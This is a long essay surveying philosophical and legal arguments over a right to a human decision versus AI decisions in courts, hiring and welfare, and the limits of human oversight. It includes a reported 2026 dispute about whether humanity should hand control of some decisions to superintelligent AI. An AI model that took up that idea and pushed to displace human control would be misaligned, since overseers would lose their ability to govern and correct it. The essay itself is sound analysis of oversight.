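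The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term *recognition respect* in 1977 for the respect that everyone can claim simply as a person. He contrasted it with the esteem that people earn by their merits. A judge may think little of a burglar's character and still owe him recognition respect.

For Susienka, someone bears the moral weight of a decision when they endorse it as right for the particular person it affects, aware of what it will do to that person's life. Someone who merely reports a program's result has not done this. Susienka considers the objection that an AI court would treat everyone as equals, since everyone would face the same unbiased system. She replies that the system would treat people alike, but nobody would be recognizing them as human beings of equal worth.

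This differs from answerability, which concerns what a judge can do when challenged. Susienka also cares about the judge's state of mind, and writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". But a judge sentencing her thirtieth burglar of the month may feel very little. If the burglar has a complaint against her, a right to a human decision does not secure the respect Susienka wants for him. If he has no complaint, bearing the weight just means taking responsibility, and Susienka's argument moves closer to Tasioulas's. Feeling the weight is also not enough, since the members of the Seattle committee may well have felt it keenly.

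Susienka objects when an identifiable person, such as a judge or doctor, hands a machine a duty they already owe to someone. She thinks this can be wrong even if the machine makes no mistake, whereas philosophers who write about "responsibility gaps" usually worry that nobody will be to blame when it does make one. She treats self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as different cases because they often have to act too fast for people to take back control, and because they don't involve the same relationships of care.

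Susienka names liberty, health and relationships because she thinks people are most vulnerable in these areas. A judge can imagine losing her freedom and a doctor can fall ill, and Susienka believes this shared vulnerability makes it possible for a human decision-maker to show compassion. But most people can also imagine losing their jobs, and many have lost one, so her reasoning gives no grounds for leaving work off the list.

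Susienka leaves the exact boundary to public deliberation partly because drawing it means choosing which values to protect and which risks to accept for the benefits of AI. Her other reason comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when citizens stop feeling responsible for their society. She worries that people who hand over hard decisions will lose the ability to make them. For example, judges who have to apply a harsh law to a real person are more likely to ask whether the law is just. Citizens who left the boundary to experts would give up some of the same responsibility.

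Public deliberation is a good way to settle whether the right covers, say, a disputed surgical waiting list. It is less suitable for deciding whether the right covers prisoners, who are unpopular and in many countries cannot vote, because a right that protects people from a majority's indifference cannot depend entirely on what the majority decides.

### Whether a machine could take responsibility

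Susienka's whole argument depends on the premise that an AI system cannot bear moral weight. She grants that AI systems are agents in a basic sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But in her view they lack self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours and our vulnerability. Without these, she argues, they can neither make genuine moral judgments nor show anyone recognition respect.

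A chatbot can write that it takes full responsibility for a criminal sentence, as a judge might, but the statement commits it to nothing. If the sentence turns out to be unjust, the chatbot will feel no shame, cannot resign and has no reputation or freedom to lose. The premise is therefore plausible for present systems.

Susienka's reasons for it are not equally good. Companies have no bodies or feelings, yet people hold them responsible, demand apologies from them and take them to court. She could reply that a company acts through human beings, who do have feelings. That is true, but it suggests that what matters is the ability to respond to blame and make amends, which does not obviously require a human body.

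The premise is also a claim about what machines are like, so it could become false. Tasioulas limits his version to AI as we know it and to the kind of general AI that researchers such as Stuart Russell anticipate. If engineers built a machine that could truly commit itself, both arguments would lose their main support. Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom would likewise lose its main support if computers became wise.

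Susienka's fallback argument is that even a machine able to take responsibility would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another. But judges acquire their duties to defendants through their office. From her first day in court, a judge who moves to a new city owes justice to people she has never met. If a parliament appointed such a machine as a judge, Susienka would have to explain why the duties of the office did not come with the appointment. She could say that only a fellow member of the community may hold the office, but that is a different argument, about who has the standing to judge.

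Her argument covers imprisonment and serious medical decisions, and probably child custody. It seems to support a right to opt out of AI decisions more than a ban on them, since she would let people have AI judges if they want them. But her other concern, that judges degrade themselves by handing over their responsibilities, remains even when the defendant agrees to an AI judge.

### Judges who could be judged

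Tasioulas calls the value of being judged by a fellow member *reciprocity*. An official commits to applying the law, a citizen acts on an understanding of the same law, and each is answerable to it. In a trial, the two sides argue their cases, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered their arguments. Tasioulas describes this as a relationship between human beings who can all act on reasons, and also between members of one political community.

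The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, develop a similar idea, which they call role reversibility. It can be set out in four steps:

1. In a democracy, those who judge should in principle be able to stand where the judged person stands.
2. This makes judgment a form of self-rule, in which a community applies its laws to itself.
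3. A machine cannot stand in the defendant's place.
4. Judgment by a machine is therefore not self-rule, however good its verdicts are.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be on trial themselves. They also suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

"In principle" has to be read generously. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is usually a citizen whom the state cannot deport, and few people think that only immigrants should decide immigration cases. So it must be enough that the judge lives under the same legal system and could face some court in it, even if she could never face the same order.

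Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it, so it may be necessary for human judges but not for machines. One such end might be restraint. Human judges who could never be defendants might favor harsh punishments or protect the privileges of their own class, whereas a program has no class to protect. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not accept this, because they think role reversibility matters whatever its results. The two sides disagree about whether there would still be grounds to object to AI judges if their verdicts were as fair as those of human judges.

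Several Caribbean countries have long sent their final appeals, including death penalty cases, to judges in London who do not live under the laws they apply. Some people in those countries value the distance because it makes the judges hard to influence. Others find the arrangement humiliating for an independent country, even when the judgments are good. Their objection suggests that reciprocity matters apart from results. But the judges in London are human, so the critics are objecting that the judges do not belong to the community, and being human is at most a precondition of belonging.

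In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Volokh had anticipated this kind of objection. He distinguishes compassionate judges from compassionate judgments and says that a panel could select the program whose decisions it found most compassionate. He is right if mercy is just a lighter sentence where the circumstances call for one. But if mercy is a concession by someone who could have insisted on the full penalty and may one day need mercy too, a program can only reproduce its effects, though a prisoner who goes home a year early may not care much about the difference.

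### Decisions in the public's name

Alon Harel, a legal philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his co-author Dorfman argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) that some decisions have to be made in the name of the public and that an algorithm's decisions cannot be. They argue that this affects whether governments may legitimately replace officials with AI. On this view, a judge's four-year sentence for a burglary would be the community's own response to the crime, while the same sentence from a program would only be an outcome that the state enforces.

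A government might answer that it can pass a law making the program's decisions its own. German lawyers already treat automatic speed limits as official acts. Dorfman and Harel would have to reply that legal status is not enough, presumably because acting for the public involves trying to judge from the public's point of view, which a program cannot do. That position is reasonable, but it makes the argument very broad, since a parking fine is also a decision in the public's name.

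The argument also implies that if a program sentences the burglar, the whole public has failed to act for itself, so his neighbors seem to have as much reason to object as he does. The speaker in the OxTalks listing suggested that broader principles of justice, which do not reduce to individual rights, might often serve the purposes of a right to a human decision better. This seems to be such a case. The argument would also explain why a defendant could not waive a human judge, which is otherwise a puzzle about exclusion. The public owes a human judge to itself, so the defendant cannot give that up on its behalf.

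### Private employers and universities

Dorfman and Harel's argument does not apply to private bodies, because a supermarket that rejects a job applicant is not acting in the public's name. A state university arguably is, so its applicants could claim a right to a human decision when applicants to a private university could not. Constitutional rights also often bind the state and not private organizations, so this difference has precedent, though it may look arbitrary.

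Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value role reversibility as a part of self-rule, and employees do not usually govern the firm that employs them. The idea therefore applies better to a workers' cooperative, or to a committee of professors deciding whether to give a colleague tenure, than to most companies. Roles can also reverse without self-rule. Recruiters were once applicants, most managers can lose their jobs and admissions tutors once applied to university themselves.

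Answerability extends further into private life, but it applies more clearly to dismissal than to hiring. Dismissal for misconduct resembles a criminal case because the employee knew the rules, someone must establish what she did, and she faces a penalty. Job applicants have not lived under the firm's rules and are not used to having anyone answer to them. The woman with 59 points might have received the same two-line email from a human recruiter. If she is entitled to have someone answer for her rejection, employers were violating that right long before they had computers, and the remedy would be to make human recruiters give reasons too.

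Susienka's appeal to roles divides these cases similarly. A manager has continuing duties to her staff and a university has duties to its students, so firing and expulsion are closer to Susienka's examples than hiring and admission are. An applicant is still a stranger, and although the firm owes her recognition respect, as it owes everyone, nobody there has a special duty to her that a program could take over.

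The right to a human decision might still cover hiring and admission because of the power over others that Shany connects with rank. Courts have this power over everyone, which is one reason they have to answer for how they use it. An employer comes close to having it only when applicants have few alternatives, for example when every large firm in a city buys its applicant scores from the same company.

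## The rival view: a right to the better decision

Tasioulas, Susienka and the defenders of role reversibility describe what people may lose when a machine decides about them, but people also lose something when a human makes a mistake that a machine would have avoided. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human judgment, which had a much lower success rate, and families left with bad pipes gained little from having a person choose where to look.

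According to the *better-decision argument*, people have a claim to the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. On this view, the burglar can complain if his four-year sentence is wrong or if the court passed over a more reliable way of reaching it, but not merely because a program chose it.

### Fifty more mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for housing assistance, and the rules determine who qualifies. Human officials would get 150 cases wrong, and a program would get 100 wrong. Insisting on human officials would therefore lead to 50 more wrong decisions.

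The officials and the program would not make all the same mistakes. Perhaps both would get the same 40 cases wrong, the officials alone another 110, and the program alone another 60. Choosing the officials would then spare those 60 people a wrong decision but give 110 others one.

Stories about automation are usually about one of the 60. Huq retells one from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor. She lost federal housing assistance as a result, and nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it a poor guide to policy, because what matters is the whole mix of mistakes a system produces. There are no such stories about the 110, because nobody will ever tell them that a program would have got their case right.

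### Huq's search for a justification

Huq looked for a general justification of the right in accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the character of the state's decision, and effects on everyone else. He considered only decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data.

Accuracy gives little support to a right to a human decision. Courts promise each defendant a procedure with an acceptable risk of error, not a correct verdict, which is why they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. If a program has the lower error rate, a concern for accuracy favors the program. Huq cites a study by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who estimated that relying on a program's forecasts could halve repeat offending among people released after domestic violence charges, from 20% to 10%. He acknowledges that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict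 an individual's violence. If they are right, accuracy is no reason to use the program, but it is also little reason to trust a judge's prediction.

A person may also want to take part in the decision, even if taking part changes nothing. Huq doubts that American law protects this interest for its own sake. Defendants may represent themselves, but only within strict rules, and most speak through a lawyer. He also argues that dignity can be a reason to prefer a machine. A welfare claimant who goes before an official has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge her in a hurry or dislike her. She might find a program less humiliating. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is sometimes "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

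This is a good argument against exclusion, but a claimant who would rather face a program loses nothing if others may opt out of it. Some theorists also hold that a state's authority over people depends on their taking part personally in its legal processes. Huq does not find this compelling, but he concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to it. Anyone who starts from that premise can accept most of his article and still believe in a right to a human decision.

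The interest in giving reasons is more practical, because people know things about their own cases that a database may lack. Having a human review the program's refusals could remedy this, but Huq replies that such review can be "undue process", the legal scholar Adam Samaha's term for procedure that does more harm than good.

Suppose, for example, that 200 people appeal against a refusal from the housing program, and 50 of them qualify. The reviewer reverses 40 of those 50 refusals, but also 45 of the 150 that were correct. The total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 105, although the reviewer was right about most people in both groups. Each mistaken reversal may also take a home from someone who qualifies. Huq adds that the people who appeal are likely to be those with money, education and confidence, not those with the best cases.

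Huq's evidence comes mainly from criminal justice. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the federal sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. The research on overrides is stronger evidence because it measured errors. Two judges who sentence differently may both be reasonable, and Huq notes that disparity does not prove a fault.

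He would rather correct the program for everyone than correct its results one at a time. If it leaves out a relevant fact, engineers should add it, and auditors should test the program regularly. These fixes would help future applicants more than they would help Taylor. An audit might show that a background check confuses people with similar names without showing which of last year's refusals were wrong. Whether review does harm also depends on the reviewer. One who wrongly reversed only 15 correct refusals would have cut total errors from 100 to 75. Many people would also accept a few undeserved grants to keep a qualifying family from losing its home.

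Huq rejects the claim that only humans treat people as individuals, and he doubts that the state owes reasons for everything it does. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away cases without explaining why. Where reasons are necessary, he thinks designers can build them into a program in advance. Tasioulas would reply that the designers' reasons concern defendants in general, not the particular defendant being judged.

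The last concern is automation's effect on third parties. Automation makes power easier to use, so a government may use more of it. It may also strengthen organizations that already hold the most data, and it may stop the law from developing through judges' rulings on new cases. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks an individual right is the wrong remedy, because it works only when individuals have the time and resources to use it. He allows one exception. If keeping a person in control of armed drones led to fewer strikes without seriously harming a war effort, there might be a duty to keep one, even though nobody in particular would have a right to a human decision.

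### A well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of the right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if the predicted rates match what happens, so that about 60 of every 100 people given a 60% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's right also requires that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the usual standards of its industry, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. The state should also not use a program where there is nothing suitable for it to predict. Huq cites teacher evaluation as a possible example, because there may be no good measure of what a teacher contributes. The teachers whom Washington dismissed because of their IMPACT scores might have won on that ground without claiming a right to a human decision.

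The law professor Cary Coglianese gave this position its usual name in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. He restates Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. If machines do better "along relevant dimensions", he sees at least a prima facie case against a right to worse decisions by humans. He points out that people in some administrative proceedings can wait years for a decision, while eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically. Customers who have used eBay's system are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He suggests that people may in time demand a right to machine decisions.

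A dispute over a secondhand camera is weak evidence of what people want in court. A deeper problem is that the phrase "relevant dimensions" in Coglianese's principle is ambiguous. If one of those dimensions is having somebody answer for the decision, a less accurate human decision could be better overall, and the principle would be compatible with a right to a human decision. If only correct and unbiased results count, the principle does exclude such a right, but it then rests on a premise that Tasioulas and Susienka deny.

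*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) has the same gap. It attributes most objections to AI decisions to anthropocentric assumptions rather than evidence about quality, and calls for the same accountability for humans and AI. The first point is fair against people who simply assume humans judge better. But Susienka objects even to correct AI decisions, and she would ask how anyone could hold a program accountable the way we hold a judge accountable.

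### Machines that attempt moral judgment

In 2020 Huq thought machines were good at prediction but could not make ethical decisions, and would not be able to for the foreseeable future, so he did not propose machine judges for difficult trials. Coglianese also accepted that humans might be better at "fundamental value choices".

Language models now write moral arguments and draft legal opinions. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) cites research on judges in Shenzhen, China, who revise opinions drafted by an AI system. Cox, a law professor at Fordham, observes that the old case for keeping humans wherever a decision has a moral element now looks vulnerable, because it rested partly on what machines could not do. If Huq made an exception for hard trials only because of the technology's limits at the time, his argument now extends to murder trials, where defenders of the right to a human decision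 are most confident.

But Huq had a second reason for the limit, which would remain even if models improved. A program needs a target that people can check. A parole board's prediction has one, at least for the prisoners it releases, because they either reoffend or they don't. Nothing that happens later will show whether a man who killed in a panic deserved three years or ten. Researchers can measure how often a program agrees with past judges, but by that measure it could never do better than they did. They can ask experts which opinion is more persuasive, as Volokh proposed, but a persuasive opinion may still be wrong. In such a case nobody can count the program's mistakes or the judges', so there are no figures like the 150 and the 100 to compare. This is a reason to doubt the better-decision argument in hard trials, but it isn't evidence that humans do better in them.

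### What could be worth fifty mistakes

Before anyone knows whose case will go wrong, each of the 1,000 applicants faces a 15% chance of a wrong decision from an official and a 10% chance from the program. Where people can count mistakes like this, defenders of the right have to explain what a human decision offers that justifies the extra five percentage points of risk.

Almost nothing is lost when a program decides who gets a parking permit. Someone wrongly refused has to park a few streets away, and hardly anyone needs an official to take moral responsibility for a loss that small, so the council should use the program.

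A prisoner has a much stronger interest than a motorist seeking a parking permit in having someone answer for the decision, but he also has a much stronger interest in its being correct. Higher stakes therefore cannot by themselves explain why accountability should outweigh correctness in court but not at the parking office. A better explanation is that a prison sentence, unlike a permit refusal, blames someone in the community's name, so the prison case involves a value that the permit case lacks entirely.

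How much that value can justify depends on how serious the mistakes are. It might justify 50 sentences that are each a month too long, but it is hard to believe that it justifies imprisoning 50 more innocent people. Anyone who thinks it does should be willing to tell those people so. A defender of the right can accept this, because a right to a human judge, like most human rights, could have limits. It could hold while the gap in accuracy is small and give way if the gap becomes very large.

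The case for an opt-out also depends on who bears the added risk, and it is stronger when that is mostly the person who asks for the human. A defendant who insists on a judge accepts the extra risk of a wrongful conviction, which is his choice to make. But if the judge errs in his favor, the harm falls on other people, such as the next victim of a violent man she releases.

The best reply to the better-decision argument is that people value some procedures for reasons other than their results. If a committee of experts reliably chose better governments than voters do, most citizens would still want elections. An election gives each of them an equal say in who rules, and gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. So the procedure with the best results isn't always the one people should have.

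The comparison only partly supports the case for human judges, though. A defendant gets no vote on her sentence, and a human judge has power over her just as a program would. A jury is closer to an election, since ordinary citizens take part in it. Voters could also elect a parliament that introduced sentencing programs, and then there would also be a democratic argument for the programs.

AI companies argued publicly over the same question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They reportedly reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr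 Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his earlier remarks. According to Mills, he had said both that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI and that people would want to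 stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions were worse as a result.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car. This distinction works for cars but not for sentencing a burglar, which is both a task with a clear end and an act of government.

### Better by what standard

Even a simple count of mistakes assumes that they are equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 cases are criminal trials, and the mistakes divide like this:

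| | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Program | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The program makes 50 fewer mistakes but convicts 30 more innocent people. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the judges' mistakes have a weighted total of 600 and the program's 820, so the judges are better. The program is better only if a wrongful conviction is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Engineers could adjust the program to convict less often, but somebody would first have to choose the ratio, which can't be determined by testing the program.

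Cox calls this kind of doubt *normative uncertainty*, being unsure what one ought to do even when one knows all the facts. She thinks supporters of the better-decision argument wrongly assume that people know what "better" means, and that when people don't know, they can simply pick a standard and build it in. This ignores how bad it would be to pick the wrong one. A program built on the wrong ratio would apply it in all 1,000 trials. Judges with different views would treat like cases differently, which is also unfair, but they would not all make the same moral mistake.

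Cox asks how many cases a single choice should settle. Designers of self-driving cars have to decide in advance for every car, because there is no time to deliberate in a crash. Courts exist partly to consider hard questions as they arise, which favors deciding case by case. She does not claim to have a general answer. Her argument is not an objection to all machines, since engineers are already working on systems that treat their own objectives as uncertain. It does suggest that the better-decision argument is most secure for decisions like parking permits, where people largely agree about what counts as a mistake.

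The other half of Cox's article addresses those who, like Tasioulas, want a court's stated reasons to be the ones that produced its decision. Cox argues that good human judges often can't offer this either. Imagine a judge who is 60% sure that a statute allows a landlord to evict a family. She thinks a wrongful eviction would be much worse than a wrongful delay, so she rules for the family. Her written opinion will probably defend the reading of the statute that favors them, without mentioning that she thought it less likely to be correct. She has responded sensibly to her doubts and hidden no prejudice, but her opinion does not fully explain her ruling.

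This is a more serious problem for Tasioulas than the familiar complaint that judges rationalize, because it affects judges at their best. Some judges publish their doubts, but when a judge doesn't, the losing landlord is in much the same position as the inventor whose verdict came from one program and whose legal opinion came from another. Even then, the judge has committed herself to the ruling, and others can call on her to defend it. Cox's argument therefore weakens the case from explanation but leaves the case from answerability mostly intact.

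### Agency without a right to a human decision

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl reaches a verdict close to Huq's by examining the right Europeans already have under Article 22 of the GDPR. He reviews the right's purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would protect *human agency* rather than human decisions as such, by giving people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

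Engineers use "human in the loop" to mean a person who has to act before a system's output takes effect. Adams-Prassl wants people involved before, after and above the loop as well. At the firm with 2,000 applications, this might mean staff representatives help decide what the program measures, the woman with 59 points can challenge her score, and an outside body checks the whole system.

These measures could do more for most applicants than a recruiter who approves rejections without reading them. Article 22's failure is weaker evidence against the moral right, because the article leaves out so many decisions. Having a person hear a challenge is also a form of human review, so Adams-Prassl may be keeping the weakest version of the right under another name.

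## What counts as a human decision

Nobody can settle which decisions the right should cover without saying what it gives people. Suppose the firm with 2,000 applications has to give every applicant a human decision. If a manager only has to sign the program's list of rejections, the firm can comply in a minute, and legislators could extend the right to parking fines and phone contracts while adding almost no work. If someone has to spend ten minutes on each application, the firm needs 333 hours, more than eight weeks of one person's work, and legislators would have to be more selective about what the right covers.

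What a right to a human decision should give applicants depends on its purpose. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, finds it unclear what policymakers want human overseers to achieve. The aims he lists are better performance, the value of human agency and having somebody to hold responsible. Having a person check one application in twenty might improve the program's performance, but it would not help the other nineteen applicants if each is owed somebody who will answer for the rejection.

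### From designing the system to deciding alone

People can be involved in a decision to very different degrees.

| What a person does | At the firm | Does anyone weigh the applicant's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the system | An engineer chooses what the program measures | No |
| Sets the threshold | A manager chooses the cut-off of 60 | No |
| Signs the output | A manager approves the list of rejections | Only if the manager opens the files |
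| Reviews on request | A recruiter reconsiders a rejection | Yes, but only if she complains |
| Decides with advice | A recruiter reads each application next to its score | Yes, if the recruiter is willing to depart from the score |
| Decides alone | A recruiter reads each application without a score | Usually |

It is hard for an observer to tell whether someone made a decision with a program's advice or just signed off on its output. A recruiter who agrees with every rejection the program recommends may have studied all the applications or none of them. Counting disagreements doesn't show which happened, because a careful recruiter has few reasons to disagree with a good program.

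A person who makes the final decision may have little left to decide. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of public consultations. If a program sorts thousands of replies into themes, ministers still choose the policy, but the themes influence which policies look reasonable. A language model that summarizes a job application has a similar influence on the recruiter, since several different summaries could all be accurate.

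### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Palmiotto studied this problem in migration and asylum, where governments often answer criticism by saying that the tool did not make the final decision. One of the four categories in her taxonomy is the *solely automated decision*, in which no human plays a meaningful part. The other three cover systems that leave the final decision to an official.

*Automated triage* sorts cases for officials. After Brexit, Britain received more than seven million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and a program assigned them to caseworkers by complexity. *Automated suspicion* marks people for investigation. To detect sham marriages, a British system has sorted engaged couples into green and red categories since 2019. Officials could delay the wedding of a couple in the red category by up to 70 days, and some raided homes to see whether the couple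 shared a bed. *Automated evidence* helps prove a fact. Britain accused tens of thousands of foreign students of cheating on an English test, and canceled visas, because voice recognition software had flagged them. Audits later found many errors in the software.

Palmiotto would ask whether the outcome is a decision, what the human contributes to it, how the human uses the machine's output, and which rights are at stake. She would then hold the machine's part to the standards that already apply to people. Suspicion must be reasonable and specific to the person, and anyone facing evidence must be able to examine and challenge it. The EU's top court takes a similar approach to automated screening for terrorism. It requires a person to re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone, and states must provide the staff to do this.

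The taxonomy shows that a right limited to final decisions would miss some serious harms. An official can correct a badly sorted application by passing it to a colleague, but nobody can undo a search of a couple's bedroom. It seems sensible to count an automated flag as a decision in its own right when its consequences are serious and a later official cannot reverse them. The students had a different problem, which was that an official who could not examine the voice match could only choose whether to believe it, so she could not weigh the case.

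*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, allows a system to build a queue for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". This rule excludes the system only from refusals, and it protects people well as long as reviewers reach the end of the queue. If the aid runs out first, the program has in effect refused everyone who was still waiting.

### When humans and machines decide together

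The ICML paper *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid deciders that combine the two will blur it further. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes one such hybrid. A person and a program judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In tests on six datasets, this method performed better than humans alone and cost less.

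When two recruiters would disagree about an applicant, the program's answer determines the outcome, even though at least one person approves every outcome and the first person judges without seeing that answer. Suppose one recruiter would reject the woman with 59 points and another would interview her. If the first recruiter rejects her and the program's answer is also to reject, the process ends there. If the program's answer is to interview her, the second recruiter reads the application and invites her. The result would still match the program's answer if the recruiters swapped places.

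This arrangement gives the applicant someone who weighed her case and can answer for the result, but it does not leave the close cases to humans. Whether it satisfies the right therefore depends on why people have the right. It would probably satisfy Tasioulas's demand for answerability. It would be harder to reconcile with the view that only a fellow citizen may judge.

### What a real human decision requires

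A human decision, as defined at the start, needs a person who has authority to decide either way, weighs the case and takes responsibility. Nobody can weigh a case without time and access to the file, so having both is a fourth condition.

A reviewer must be able to override the system in practice as well as on paper. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a program that Polish job centers used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding must not hurt the reviewer's career, as it might where managers judge staff by how many files they close.

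Access means that the reviewer can see what the applicant submitted as well as the program's score and reasons. If she sees only the score, she can confirm that 59 is below the pass mark of 60, but she cannot notice that the program misread a foreign degree.

A person can also be responsible for a decision only on paper. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many of them worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without proper review.

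A recommendation can also make a decision-maker feel less responsible. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

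### Five hundred files in a day

A reviewer who has to approve or change a program's decision in 500 files during an eight-hour day has just under 58 seconds for each file if she takes no breaks.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what people can do in that time. In the study, 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They spent about 55 seconds on each table and caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure.

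If the program made 50 mistakes of that last kind in the 500 files, a reviewer who did as well as these participants would correct about 15 and approve the other 35. A trained official would probably do better, but her files would also be longer than one table. At ten minutes per file, she could review 48 a day, so the office would need eleven reviewers to finish 500 in a day.

She could instead skim 450 files in 20 seconds each and spend more than six minutes on each of the other 50. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses a version of this in which the program refers the cases with the least certain predictions to a person. That is a better use of her time, but the program then determines who gets a human decision, and it may assign high confidence to a prediction that is badly wrong.

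### How people respond to a machine's advice

Researchers have tested whether people reviewing AI recommendations use their own judgment or defer to the AI, a tendency called automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants repeatedly picked three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favored neither group. When the recommendations favored one group exclusively, participants favored the same group up to 90% of the time.

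That is a large effect, but the study's design made it easy to agree with the program. The participants were not choosing for a real employer, and because the four men were equally qualified, following the advice did not mean picking a worse candidate. Still, the firm's reviewers may often face near-ties like these, and if many employers use a program with a small bias, one group could lose a lot of interviews.

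Beck and colleagues also found that participants flagged fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right figure themselves. Many offices similarly discourage corrections by requiring a written justification for overriding the program but none for accepting its output. In the same study, offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference, while those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

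Expertise seems to help people resist incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the American public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which had tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work.

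Judges appear to be fairly independent of risk assessment tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes the first randomized trial of risk assessments in real cases, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessments followed 70% of the recommendations, but were no better or worse at identifying who would reoffend than judges who did not receive them. The review finds no sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and cites evidence that the tools' influence fell over time.

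Independence does not guarantee good decisions, though. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm. In those cases, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% were more accurate. According to *Man and machine*, the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The better judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances.

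These results fit the four conditions reasonably well. A judge has secure authority, sees the file and signs the decision in her own name, whereas the Polish advisers had heavy workloads and nervous managers. The conditions make a decision genuinely human, but not necessarily accurate. That matters less if the person is there to answer for the decision than if they are there to catch the machine's mistakes.

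### Ben Green's warning

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable, because a government can point to the official who is supposed to correct it. When something goes wrong, that official may get the blame instead of those who chose the system. Green wanted agencies to show, before introducing an algorithm, that using one is justified at all and that any planned oversight works.

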